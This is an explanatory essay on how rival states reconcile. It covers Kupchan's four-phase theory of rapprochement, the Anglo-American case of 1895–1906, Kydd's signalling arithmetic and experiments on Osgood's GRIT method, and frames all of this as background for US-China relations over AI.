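# How rival powers have become partners, and what that implies for the United States and China on AI

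## What rapprochement is, and the four-phase account of how it happens

Rapprochement is the move by two states from armed rivalry to a relationship in which both expect to coexist peacefully. It goes further than a truce or a thaw, because the two governments stop regarding each other as military threats. Britain and the United States made this move between 1895 and 1906, Norway and Sweden in the three decades after 1905, and Argentina and Brazil from 1979. *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), by the American political scientist Charles Kupchan, gives the best-known account of how it happens. The book compares some twenty successes and failures from the thirteenth century to the present and draws from them a sequence of four phases.

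People now ask this question about the United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival* (Echevarria, 2026), an essay for the US Army War College, lists China, Russia and Iran as America's three current interstate rivals, and notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy calls for a "favorable balance of military power" against China. Each government therefore has reason to see the other's progress in AI as a possible military danger, and to doubt any promise to limit it. Kupchan did not think a US-Chinese rapprochement futile. But in a passage that a reviewer quotes in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), Kupchan expected it to come less easily and go less far than the British-American one.

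### The terms

A rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states see each other as military threats and plan accordingly, as India and Pakistan have done since 1947. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson count two states as rivals only if they compete and see each other as threatening enemies. France and Germany still competed for leadership in Europe after 1955, but their rivalry had ended because neither saw the other as a threat to its security.

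Other scholars identify rivalries by counting clashes instead. Diehl and Goertz, in *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816, each a confrontation between the same pair of states, and class 63 of them as enduring. Perception is a better guide for studying how rivalries end, because states can fear each other without fighting. Brazil and Argentina last went to war in the 1820s but stayed hostile and suspicious until the 1980s.

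Détente is an easing of tension between rivals who still see each other as threats. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control agreements in 1972 but kept their war plans ready. Kupchan attributes the long absence of war between them mainly to deterrence, so he does not count it as the kind of peace the book is about.

In a rapprochement the perception of threat itself goes, as it did between Argentina and Brazil. Kupchan offers several signs by which to recognize such a peace:

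- undefended borders, or troops withdrawn from contested areas
- no war plans against each other
- a neutral or even favourable reaction when the other side raises its defence spending
- joint political institutions
- evidence that leaders, and eventually publics, consider war extremely remote

The reaction to defence spending is perhaps the most telling of these tests, since rivals in a détente would fail it. But rapprochement does not require a treaty of friendship or a common identity. Kupchan compares the two states to feudal lords who have given up plundering each other but have not promised to help each other.

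A security community is a group of states with shared rules and some shared identity, among whom war is no longer expected. The European Community is an example. The political scientist Karl Deutsch popularized the term, and Koschut quotes his definition of it as a group with a sense of community, and with institutions or practices strong enough to make peaceful change reasonably certain over a long period. Some states go further and merge into a union, as the American states did in 1789. Kupchan puts rapprochement, security community and union on one scale of "stable peace". Many pairs of states reach rapprochement and go no further.

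In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe. Peru and Ecuador, for example, both sent patrols and set up small posts in border country that each claimed. Colaresi and colleagues recount that when the patrols collided, one or both governments would accuse the other of trying to expand, and the clash could grow if reinforcements arrived quickly. Earlier theorists, including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, had argued that two states that mainly want to be safe can stop this spiral if each can tell that the other is not expansionist. Kupchan goes further, claiming that the spiral can also run backwards, with each state acting to make the other safer until the two pass through neutrality into friendship.

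Kupchan's comparison excludes the reconciliations many people think of first. The United States became the partner of Germany and Japan after 1945, but only after it and its allies had defeated them, occupied their territory and removed their regimes. Kupchan calls such peace somewhat "artificial". It can show how occupation and reconstruction change a country, but not how two governments come to terms when both remain in power. For the same reason, the book does not treat the reconciliation of France and Germany as a separate case, though the chapter on the European Community discusses it. The exclusion suits the question of the United States and China, since nobody proposes that either country occupy the other. Kupchan also leaves out short-lived alliances against a common enemy, most of which dissolve long before the allies have made a lasting peace.

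### The four phases

Three earlier books offered their own answers. Deutsch, in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), traced security communities to communication, trade and travel, which over time gave people in different countries a "we feeling". Kenneth Boulding, in *Stable Peace* (1978), described a condition in which war is so unlikely that it does not enter anyone's calculations, and argued that mutual concessions do much to bring it about. Stephen Rock, in *Why Peace Breaks Out* (1989), argued that great powers reconcile when their economies and strategic interests complement each other, as those of a naval power and a land power may, but only if their political systems and ideologies are alike.

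Kupchan starts with Boulding's concessions, brings in Deutsch's growing contact only later, and drops Rock's requirement that rivals have similar political systems. In each phase, a state judges something new about its rival and adopts a new attitude toward it.

| Phase | What happens | What each state judges about the other | Resulting attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unilateral accommodation | One state makes a concession to its rival without a matching concession being agreed first | Intent | Hope |
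| 2. Reciprocal restraint | Both sides hold back repeatedly, each expecting the other to do the same | Motivation | Confidence |
| 3. Societal integration | Contact grows between the two countries' officials, firms, researchers and citizens | Character | Trust |
| 4. New narratives | Leaders, and then the press, teachers and writers, describe the other country as a friend | Identity | Solidarity |

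The sequence begins when a government faces more threats than it has the means to meet and chooses one adversary to reconcile with. It gives way on something important, such as a disputed border or a garrison in contested territory. The concession has to leave the state open to exploitation. A state with hostile aims would be unlikely to run that risk, so the concession is a costly signal, an act that counts as evidence about aims. If the rival takes the gain without reciprocating, or ignores it, the rivalry continues. The rival may instead make a concession of its own.

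The stronger rival usually moves first. A rebuff would do it less harm, and the other side is less likely to mistake its gesture for desperation. Kupchan told a Carnegie Council audience in 2010 that when a big power does something nice, it "makes everyone sit up and pay attention".

If the rival does respond, concessions gradually become routine rather than a gamble. Each government has seen the other hold back several times, so it can judge the other's long-term aims instead of guessing at the motive for a single withdrawal. In a rapprochement, each state mostly binds itself, by pulling back troops, ceding territory or lowering trade barriers. States moving toward a security community also bind one another, with agreed rules for settling disputes and limits that keep the strongest member from dominating the rest. During this period, governments often put off their hardest disputes until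 they have made progress on easier ones.

In the first two phases, a small circle of leaders does the work, much of it out of public view, because opponents at home can denounce any concession as weakness. In the third phase, ministries, companies and ordinary citizens become involved. Officials meet routinely. Companies that profit from the opening start lobbying to preserve it, and leaders begin to defend the policy in public, which makes it more likely to outlast their time in office.

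Through this contact, each side learns about how the other governs itself. Each begins to attribute the other's friendly conduct, which it had earlier attributed to circumstances, to values and institutions. Kupchan uses this change to distinguish trust from confidence. A government has confidence when it expects, from the other state's record, that the other will not exploit its next concession. Once it trusts the other, it has formed a view of that state's character and will forgo precautions even when it cannot be sure of the other's motives.

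In the last phase, each country changes how it speaks of the other. Officials usually change their vocabulary first, and newspapers, schools, novels and plays follow. The new language tends to emphasize kinship and to retell the past with less attention to old wars and more to common values. In the British-American case, people came to speak of war between the two countries as "fratricide". Rapprochement requires only that the two countries' identities become compatible, while the members of a security community come to share an identity in part.

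Kupchan offers the sequence as an ideal type, which no single case fits exactly. It can also run in reverse. When a partnership breaks down, according to Kupchan, hostile narratives come first, then the two societies draw apart, and military competition returns last. If that is right, a hostile turn in how the two countries talk about each other is an earlier warning sign than a military buildup.

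### Triggers and conditions

Most rivals never begin rapprochement, and Kupchan names three things that can prompt it. The first is strategic necessity, meaning that a state lacks the resources to deal with all the threats it faces. Replying to critics in the roundtable that Taliaferro introduced, Kupchan accepted that the pressure can also come from worsening politics or economic conditions at home. In Brazil, for example, moderates within the military government wanted calmer relations abroad to undercut hardliners in the security services. For another pair of rivals, the question would be whether either government faces more problems, abroad or at home, than it can manage while keeping up the rivalry.

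Another common trigger is a strong state's willingness to hold back. The most powerful state in a region need not make the first concession, but it must be prepared to give up some of the advantages its strength would bring. If it remains confrontational, its weaker neighbours tend to band together against it.

Leaders must also be willing to take the risk, since the policy exposes their country to exploitation and leaves them open to political attack at home. Such leaders often take office through a change of government. Indonesia gave up its campaign against Malaysia only after General Suharto replaced President Sukarno. Wars and revolutions can give leaders a similar opening.

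Kupchan argues that these triggers start the process, but how far it goes depends on three further conditions, one helpful and two necessary.

Institutionalized restraint is helpful but not essential. It means that a government works under real limits at home, such as a constitution, a parliament or independent courts. Kupchan expects such governments to be more willing to limit themselves abroad. Outsiders can follow their debates and judge their aims, their leaders face consequences for breaking promises, and they can more easily win support for a change of course. Institutionalized restraint differs from strategic restraint, which means actually withholding power in dealings with other states. Stable peace requires strategic restraint, but governments with few limits at home have sometimes practised it.

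Two countries have compatible social orders when closer contact between them strengthens the groups that hold power in each. Kupchan considers how power is shared among classes and among ethnic, racial and religious groups, and whether the economy is open or closed, agrarian or industrial, capitalist or socialist. Countries with incompatible orders can still make the early concessions, but in the third phase a powerful group, such as landowners or merchants, sees what it would lose from integration and tries to block it. Applying this to a particular case means working out who would lose from closer ties and whether they are strong enough to prevent them.

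Cultural commonality means similar practices and symbols, chiefly in ethnicity, race and religion; language mattered little in Kupchan's cases. It matters at the beginning, when a hard-pressed government is choosing which of its enemies to approach, and at the end, when leaders need material for a story of kinship. Kupchan thinks it can change. Peoples who think each other alien may come to see each other as kin, and reconciliation may be the cause. Anyone applying the condition therefore has to find out what the two peoples thought of each other before rapprochement began.

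Kupchan concluded that peace of this kind does not require democracy, which went against much of what American policymakers believed in 2010. Military juntas ruled both Brazil and Argentina when their rapprochement began, and Suharto, who made peace with Malaysia, was responsible for killing hundreds of thousands of people in Indonesia. Kupchan advises judging a possible partner more by its conduct abroad than by its form of government.

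Kupchan also concludes that trade follows political reconciliation. Once diplomats have begun a peace, commerce can deepen it by creating firms and workers with a stake in it, but trade between two countries may also keep growing while their strategic competition continues. "Diplomacy, not trade or investment, is the currency of peace", he writes in the opening chapter of *How Enemies Become Friends*, excerpted by the Council on Foreign Relations. He also lists the commercial ties between the United States and China among those that conventional opinion had mistaken for investments in peace.

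## Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1906: the whole sequence in one case

For most of the nineteenth century, Britain was the main foreign adversary of the United States. The two countries fought only once, in the War of 1812, but Britain had the world's strongest navy and could attack by land from Canada, which it held. Adams's thesis *Our Brothers Across the Ocean?* (2002) describes quarrels over Oregon, over cruisers that British yards built for the Confederacy, and over fishing and sealing. Yet by 1906 Britain had stopped preparing for war with the United States. Kupchan calls this the only time on record that one leading world power has peacefully replaced another.

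### Why Britain needed fewer enemies

Britain was losing its lead in industry and naval power. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing output fell from about 23 percent in 1880 to 18.5 percent in 1900, while the American share rose from under 15 percent to nearly 24. The historian Paul Kennedy counted 38 British battleships in 1883 and 40 for all other powers together. By 1897 Britain had 62 and the others had 96.

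France and Russia became allies in 1894, and Germany began a large naval programme in 1898. The South African War, which began in October 1899, drew in about 450,000 British and imperial troops and made Britain unpopular across Europe. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote in December 1900 that Britain had to match the French and Russian fleets combined, even without counting the growing navies of Germany, Japan and the United States. In September 1901 he warned the cabinet that keeping level with the two next-largest navies "would be beyond the strength of this country" if the Americans built as many ships as they could afford.

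### Venezuela: the opening concession

Britain made the first concession in a boundary dispute between Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana. Kupchan calls this phase unilateral accommodation. At first, Britain was willing to arbitrate only over land beyond the Schomburgk line, which the explorer Robert Schomburgk had surveyed around 1840. In an official statement in The Gazette, the government's journal of record, it claimed an "undoubted right" to the land inside the line.

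In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded arbitration and declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, took more than four months to reply, in two despatches. One dealt with the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of opposing European expansion in the Americas. In the other, *Lord Salisbury to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, he disputed Olney's account of the facts. On 17 December President Grover Cleveland indirectly threatened war in a message to Congress.

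Salisbury then accepted arbitration, even over the inner territory, which Britain had refused to let others rule on. Britain also conceded, in practice, that Washington could intervene in a dispute between a European power and a Latin American state. But it bargained hard over the terms. *Mr. Olney to Sir Julian Pauncefote* (1896) responds to a British proposal that Venezuela should not receive any land that British subjects had genuinely occupied by January 1887. The two governments eventually agreed that fifty years' possession would establish a title.

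The tribunal that met in Paris in 1899 had two British judges, two American judges and a Russian president, but no Venezuelan member. On 3 October it awarded Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed territory. Venezuela received the land controlling the mouth of the Orinoco and a tract in the interior. Both were inside the Schomburgk line, so Britain lost some land that it had earlier refused to submit to arbitration.

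Americans disagreed about what the concession meant. When the two governments reached terms in November 1896, *The Venezuelan Dispute*, in New Zealand's Mataura Ensign, reported that the American press was generally delighted, while the "Jingoes" declared that "England backed down". Cleveland called the treaty eminently fair, according to *The Venezuela-Guiana Boundary* in the Evening Post. He had wanted a way out too. In January 1896, *The Venezuela-Guiana Trouble*, in the Poverty Bay Herald, reported that he and Olney were seeking terms that would discredit neither government.

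In return, the Cleveland administration negotiated a treaty to send future disputes to arbitration, but the Senate did not approve it. Hostility to Britain also persisted throughout the 1896 election campaign. In Kupchan's account, an opening concession is meant to show friendly aims, but Britain made this one under threat of war, so Americans could reasonably take it as a sign of weakness. The concession ended the crisis but did not settle what each country thought of the other.

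### Restraint on both sides, 1898 to 1901

Britain's next favour required much less sacrifice and won more goodwill. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, other European countries mostly sympathized with Spain. Britain stayed formally neutral but gave the Americans access to its ports and let them gather intelligence at Gibraltar and use the Hong Kong telegraph cable. It also encouraged them to annex Hawaii and the Philippines.

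Americans gave Britain credit for more than it had done. Many believed that a British naval captain had stopped the Germans from interfering with the American fleet at Manila. Adams calls this a myth, since neither the British nor the German squadron intended to intervene. Britain also had not opposed a European effort to prevent the war. Part of the goodwill therefore came from things that never happened, which is a problem for any theory in which states learn about each other from what they actually give up when they make concessions.

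The United States returned the favour during the South African War. Americans generally sided with the Boers, the settlers of Dutch descent whom Britain was fighting. President William McKinley received their envoys politely but refused to press Britain to accept mediation. Each government had now declined to exploit the other's war, which fits Kupchan's second phase, reciprocal restraint.

The dispute over a Central American canal tested this restraint further. Under the Clayton-Bulwer Treaty of 1850, the two countries could only build a canal together, and neither could fortify it. Americans became impatient with these terms in 1898, when the battleship *Oregon* took two months to sail from San Francisco around South America to the Caribbean. The Board of Trade in London thought a canal would help British commerce, but the Admiralty feared that it would strengthen the American navy and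 advised that building it was "not really in the interests of Great Britain".

The cabinet gave way for the sake of American friendship and rejected Canada's request to link the canal question to the Alaska boundary dispute. In February 1900 the secretary of state, John Hay, and the British ambassador, Sir Julian Pauncefote, signed a treaty that let the United States build and run the canal alone, as long as it stayed open to all ships in peace and war. Salisbury assured Queen Victoria that this harmed no essential British interest. He added that if Britain had refused, the Americans might have abandoned the 1850 treaty.

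Many Americans thought the treaty gave away too much. That December the Senate amended it to let American forces defend the canal, and removed the article inviting other powers to join. Lord Lansdowne, who had just become foreign secretary, thought the changes had little practical importance but resented how the Senate had presented them. He complained that it had "thrown down upon the floor" its amendments and expected Britain to "pick them up and swallow them". In March 1901 Britain rejected the amended treaty in a courteous note that left room for further talks.

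Hay reopened negotiations within three weeks, and the second Hay-Pauncefote Treaty followed in November. It let the United States police the canal and dropped the guarantee of free passage in wartime. Hay told a friend, "I have got everything I asked for." Britain got little beyond an American promise to take sole responsibility for keeping the canal neutral.

Lansdowne's handling of the quarrel shows how the British view of Washington had changed. He blamed the Senate, still trusted Hay's motives, and worried that the affair might force Hay to resign. He no longer judged the whole American government by a single hostile act of one branch, which is close to what Kupchan means by confidence.

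### Alaska and the withdrawal of British forces

In 1903 the two countries turned to the border between Alaska and Canada, where the Klondike gold rush had made access to the sea more valuable. Britain agreed to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the Lord Chief Justice of England, Lord Alverstone. President Theodore Roosevelt let London know that if the tribunal failed, he was ready to impose the American line by force. On 20 October Alverstone voted with the Americans on the main question, so the United States kept an unbroken strip of coast. Canada received two islands at the southern end of the disputed line.

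Canada lost by this concession and resented it. According to Adams, Canadians realized they could no longer expect Britain's support against the United States. Washington had conceded little beyond agreeing to a tribunal on which it could not be outvoted. Even so, the abstract of *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere*, a thesis on these years, credits the canal treaty and the Alaska settlement with starting the friendship.

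The British government was still not certain of peace. In June 1903 its military attaché in Washington wrote a secret report on how the United States might invade Canada. Lansdowne thought a war unlikely but was not ready to rule it out. In November the Committee of Imperial Defence, a new body that advised on strategy for the whole empire, considered the garrisons at Bermuda, Jamaica and St Lucia. It decided to keep enough troops there to deter European warships, but not to add more against an American invasion. It accepted that Britain could not hold the islands in a war with the United States, and relied on peace between the two countries.

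In 1904 the British government stopped including war with the United States in its defence plans. Admiral Sir John Fisher withdrew squadrons from the Western Hemisphere to concentrate the fleet closer to home, and by 1906 British troops had left Halifax and Esquimalt, their last garrisons in Canada. Meanwhile the American navy was growing quickly, and in 1906 *Jane's Fighting Ships* ranked it second only to Britain's. Britain no longer reacted to the American buildup as a rival would, which is the test Kupchan uses.

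The United States made no matching withdrawal, but it did not exploit Britain's. In February 1903 a Missouri congressman had introduced a resolution to find out on what terms Britain would cede Canada, but it won no significant support.

### Contact and the talk of kinship

Kupchan's third phase, societal integration, is hard to place third in this case because much of the contact between the two societies predated the rapprochement. James Bryce's *The American Commonwealth*, an admiring British study of the United States, appeared in 1888. Trade did not simply follow friendship either. By 1900 the United States was taking 64 percent of Jamaica's exports, which alarmed British supporters of a closer-knit empire, and Roosevelt's administration did not intend to give up its protective tariffs.

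Contact among politicians had a more direct effect. In July 1901 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who was spending the summer in London, told Lansdowne that the United States would take sole responsibility for the canal's neutrality, which removed one of the last obstacles to the second treaty. In *From International Anarchy to International Society*, the second chapter of *How Enemies Become Friends*, Kupchan (2010) also points to a slower change. Political reform in Britain had brought the two countries' social orders closer together by weakening the aristocracy, where hostility to the United States was strong.

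The new narrative began during the first crisis, although it should come last in the sequence. In January 1896, while the Venezuelan dispute was still open, Arthur Balfour, then leader of the House of Commons, told an audience in Manchester that war with the United States carried "the unnatural horror of a civil war". In 1898 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, publicly called for an Anglo-Saxon alliance. American writers took up the theme after the war with Spain. Aline Gorren's *Anglo-Saxons and Others* (1900) credited the Anglo-Saxon race with "a covenant with the Deity".

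Anglo-Saxonism held that the British and Americans of British descent shared a superior racial inheritance, and its adherents used it to justify ruling other peoples. They saw American rule in the Philippines as confirming this belief. Its story of kinship left out Black Americans and many immigrants, so it reconciled the two governments by appealing to only part of the population each ruled.

Lansdowne used the language of racial kinship only for effect. Adams found no racial sentiment in Lansdowne's private letters, but in public Lansdowne spoke of "brothers across the ocean" as the canal talks ended. He appealed to kinship again in December 1902, when Britain strained the new friendship by joining Germany in blockading Venezuela over debts.

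### Whether decline did the work

In the roundtable by Taliaferro and colleagues, the political scientist Stacie Goddard argues against Kupchan that Britain was overstretched, could not hold the Western Hemisphere, and handed it to the United States. Talk of an Anglo-Saxon bond may have helped persuade the British public to accept the retreat, but Goddard calls such narratives a "decorative sprinkling" on strategic necessity. She also finds an inconsistency. In Kupchan's account of Britain and Japan, racial difference defeats a partnership that strategy favoured, so ideas about race seem to decide that case but hardly matter in the case of Britain and the United States.

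In his roundtable response, Kupchan defends a theory with many causes, but only in general terms, and does not address this case. His book gives a more specific answer. He agrees that necessity produced the first concession, but argues that necessity alone cannot explain why a bargain became a lasting friendship. He thinks a sense of kinship first drew Britain toward the United States and later helped the friendship last. He cites Janice Bially Mattern's work on the Suez Crisis of 1956, when Washington opposed a British attack on Egypt. Mattern argues that officials in both countries used the language of shared identity to hold the relationship together while their interests diverged.

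The British record supports Goddard on the concessions themselves. Lansdowne made the largest of them without believing in Anglo-Saxonism. Kinship also poorly explains whom Britain approached. Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904, and Chamberlain himself had sought an alliance with Germany in the late 1890s.

Kupchan's argument is stronger on why the friendship lasted. Britain's alliance with Japan ended in 1923, but its friendship with the United States survived. Goddard suggests, however, that Britain may have dropped Japan because Washington disliked the alliance, which would again make power the cause. Since British weakness and the idea of kinship both favoured friendship with the United States, we cannot tell from this case alone how much each contributed.

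*Intentions in Great Power Politics* (Rosato 2021) argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident of one another's good intentions, and that Britain and the United States remained acutely uncertain of each other's throughout these years. On this view, Britain withdrew between 1904 and 1906 because it was giving up a contest, not because it trusted the United States. The invasion report of 1903 supports this argument for the early years, but by 1904 Britain was willing to leave territory exposed to the United States.

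The starting date is also open to dispute. In *Dissolving Tensions*, Myers argues that the rapprochement began before the American Civil War, and treats the Treaty of Washington of 1871 as central. Under that treaty, the two countries sent American claims over the Confederate cruisers to arbitration, and Britain lost. If Myers is right, the Venezuelan settlement continued an existing habit of arbitration, and is a poor example of how a first concession starts to improve relations between enemies.

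### What remained of the rivalry

Britain and the United States became friends without adopting a common policy. Adams describes a barren period after the Alaska verdict, when the two governments disagreed over the Russo-Japanese War and left several North American disputes unsettled.

Naval competition returned after the First World War. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the basic purpose of the Washington naval treaties of 1922 was to prevent an arms race between Britain and the United States. Another naval conference, held in Geneva in 1927, broke down because the two countries could not agree on limits for cruisers. American officers also maintained War Plan Red, a plan for war with Britain that included an invasion of Canada. The secretaries of war and the navy approved it in 1930.

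Military staffs plan for many wars they do not expect, so the plan is weak evidence of hostility. But Kupchan's own tests of stable peace include the absence of war plans. Even in this most successful case, the United States failed that test a quarter of a century after Britain had passed it.

### What made it easier

The United States could threaten Canada and Britain's Caribbean colonies, but it had no means of invading Britain across the Atlantic. If the British government had misjudged American intentions, it would have lost distant possessions but remained safe at home. Canadians were less comfortable because they shared a land border of some 4,000 miles with the United States. One contemporary warned that a single hostile gunboat on Lake Superior could cut their transcontinental railway.

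Britain also faced more dangerous rivals elsewhere. France and Russia threatened its position in Africa and Asia. Britain tried and failed to reach an accommodation with Germany, which was building a fleet across the North Sea. Every ship that Fisher brought home from the Americas was available against these rivals, so the concessions helped Britain militarily whether or not the United States made any in return.

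Finally, Britain, the leading power, was willing to give up first place in one region. It ranked the Caribbean and the Alaskan coast well below India and its home waters, and others, above all Canada, bore part of the loss. Britain could let the United States dominate the Western Hemisphere and still keep its empire and the largest navy in the world.

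## How a unilateral concession persuades a rival

Salisbury's concession over Venezuela left Americans divided about whether Britain had acted out of goodwill or fear. Any government that receives a concession has the same difficulty, because it cannot see the other government's aims. A state that plans to attack has at least as much reason to talk of peace as one that does not.

Friendly words therefore change little, and officials look for other clues to a rival's intentions. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) quotes a March 1972 conversation in which President Nixon's chief arms negotiator reported, as a hopeful sign, that the Soviet delegates were drinking less. Handshakes, cultural exchanges and small favours have the same weakness as speeches, because a hostile state could also offer them at little risk.

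### The logic in numbers

The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out mathematically when a concession persuades, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). As a simplified example, suppose a government thinks there is a 0.2 probability that its rival is security-seeking and a 0.8 probability that it is expansionist. The rival then withdraws its troops from a disputed border. Assume that a security-seeking rival would always do this, and that an expansionist one would do it with probability *q*.

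Imagine 100 such rivals. All 20 of the security-seekers withdraw, and so do some of the 80 expansionists. The government's new belief is the share of security-seekers among all those that withdraw:

new belief = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*)

| *q* | Expansionists that withdraw, out of 80 | New belief that the rival is security-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 0.67 |
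| 0.05 | 4 | 0.83 |

When *q* is 1, expansionists withdraw as readily as security-seekers, so the government learns nothing about its rival from a withdrawal. The concession becomes more persuasive as *q* falls, because expansionists are then less likely to make it.

Whether the government should respond by cooperating depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose it gets 4 if both sides cooperate, 3 if it exploits a rival that cooperates, 2 if neither cooperates, and 0 if the rival exploits it. Suppose also that a security-seeking rival will cooperate and an expansionist one will not. If the government thinks the rival is security-seeking with probability *b*, cooperating is worth 4*b* on average, and refusing is worth 3*b* + 2(1 − *b*), or 2 + *b*. Cooperating is therefore better only if *b* is greater than two thirds.

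For a concession to raise belief from 0.2 to two thirds, *q* must be 0.125 or less, meaning that at most one expansionist in eight would make the same concession. A concession with a *q* of 0.25 is evidence too, but it raises belief only to 0.5, short of two thirds, so the government should still refuse to cooperate. A rival can therefore sincerely give up something fairly important, improve its reputation, and get nothing in return.

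Kydd's own model explains where *q* comes from. Two states deal with each other twice, first over something minor and then over something important. An expansionist can exploit the other side at once, or cooperate first and exploit it later, when more is at stake. If the first issue is trivial, the expansionist will pretend to be friendly, but if it is too important, even security-seeking states will not risk cooperating.

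Kydd proved that there is always an intermediate level of stakes at which only security-seekers cooperate. This is because both kinds of state lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only expansionists give up something they want by not exploiting the other side. States that trust each other less have to start with a smaller issue. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that real governments can find this intermediate level.

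### A laboratory test of the model

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested the model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and made each player either "benign", with most to gain from mutual cooperation, or "hostile", with most to gain from exploiting a partner. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign (one in three, one in two or two in three). They played one round, guessed their partner's type, and then played a second round for up to a dollar. The first round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the second's to twice as much.

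The results supported Kydd's reasoning about which signals work. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, under 60 percent of the players who cooperated in it were benign. When it was worth twice as much, nearly 85 percent were. Pairs of benign players did best when the first round's stakes were moderate.

But people cooperated much less than the model predicts. The model implies that benign pairs should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Their cooperation rate peaked at 54 percent, when initial trust was high. When trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Some players also passed up money by being too cautious. In one condition, cooperating first earned an average of 91 cents, while defecting first earned 65.

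Yoder and Haynes think experienced officials might behave more rationally than students. But officials who misjudge a rival also lose far more than a dollar, which is a reason to expect governments to be more cautious.

### What the numbers leave out

Nobody can observe *q*, so the government receiving the concession has to estimate it. Officials who are already convinced of a rival's hostility can always justify a high estimate by saying that the withdrawn troops were obsolete or that the rival wants to lull them. If they set *q* close to 1, almost no concession will change their minds.

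The example also assumes that every security-seeking state would make the concession, so a rival that does not must be expansionist. But many security-seeking governments are too frightened to concede anything. If only half of them would withdraw, *q* must also fall by half, to 0.0625, because security-seekers must be at least eight times as likely as expansionists to make the concession.

The receiving government may also misread what its rival did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, find that misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation when they are public, but to conflict when they are private. When they are private, a government does not know how its rival saw its last move, so it cannot tell whether the rival's reply is hostile or mistaken.

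Finally, real states do not come in two fixed types. A government may contain both security-seekers and expansionists, and a new leader may change which group prevails.

### Osgood's plan for small steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a practical method before Kydd supplied the mathematics. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Osgood called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as "an arms race in reverse". An article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces the rules for the state that takes the initiative:

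- It announces each step publicly beforehand, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites some kind of response.
- It continues for a considerable time, whether or not the rival responds at once and whatever happens elsewhere.
- It takes larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.
- It varies the steps, for example between disarmament, trade, science and law, and between regions.
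- It does not let the rival predict a step before announcing it.
- It sincerely wants to reduce tension, because both allies and enemies would soon notice if it did not.

A state can invite its rival to reciprocate a concession without demanding it. *Unilateral Initiatives*, a 1965 essay, held that a step counts as genuine only if no demand for reciprocal action comes with it. Otherwise the step becomes an opening bid in a negotiation, and each side can go back to waiting for the other.

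GRIT's early steps are each too small to prove much, but in principle they can add up. Suppose an expansionist would take each of three steps with probability 0.5. The rival's belief that the state is not expansionist then rises from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, which is just enough for cooperation. The steps add up only if each is a separate test. An expansionist that has decided to feign friendship will take all three, so three steps prove no more than one. Osgood's rule about taking larger risks as the rival responds helps, because an expansionist must then risk more to keep up the pretence.

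Psychologists tested GRIT with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against a programmed opponent. In the GRIT version, the opponent stated its general intention, announced its choices and sometimes retaliated when exploited. This version drew more cooperation than three alternatives: making deceitful announcements, cooperating half the time, and silently copying the other player's last move (tit-for-tat). In the last ten rounds, the opponent cooperated every time in all four versions, and the gap closed late in those rounds.

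*Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) reports a further experiment, with 87 people sorted by whether they tended to cooperate or compete. Their opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then switched to GRIT, tit-for-tat or constant cooperation for ten more. Only GRIT led people to cooperate in response, even those who tended to compete. Constant cooperation without explanation failed, which suggests that announcing a concession and resisting exploitation both matter.

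In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) described the game to 80 players as an arms race and gave them six levels of choice instead of two. GRIT did better than tit-for-tat, and did best when the opponent could communicate. Patchen (1987) reviewed laboratory and historical studies in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary* and concluded that it generally works to reciprocate the other side's actions and add unilateral steps when both sides are stuck in competition.

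In Lindskold's and Betz's experiments, the side using GRIT followed a script. The experiments therefore show how people react to a patient opponent, but not whether a government would stay patient after several rebuffs.

### Kennedy's speech, June 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States gave up little, because it had finished a long series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn, it went on testing underground, and Kennedy could reverse the decision at any time.

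The Soviet Union responded quickly. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days after the speech. Within ten days of it, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August, eight weeks after the speech, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

Kennedy's speech was not the only cause of the progress that followed. The three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow, which Kennedy announced in the speech. He was also not following Osgood's GRIT plan. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said much later that he himself had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had had no further steps in mind.

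By autumn the exchange was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching American election year. He also found that Soviet leaders had begun to offer steps of their own. Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood, and it feared losing control of the process.

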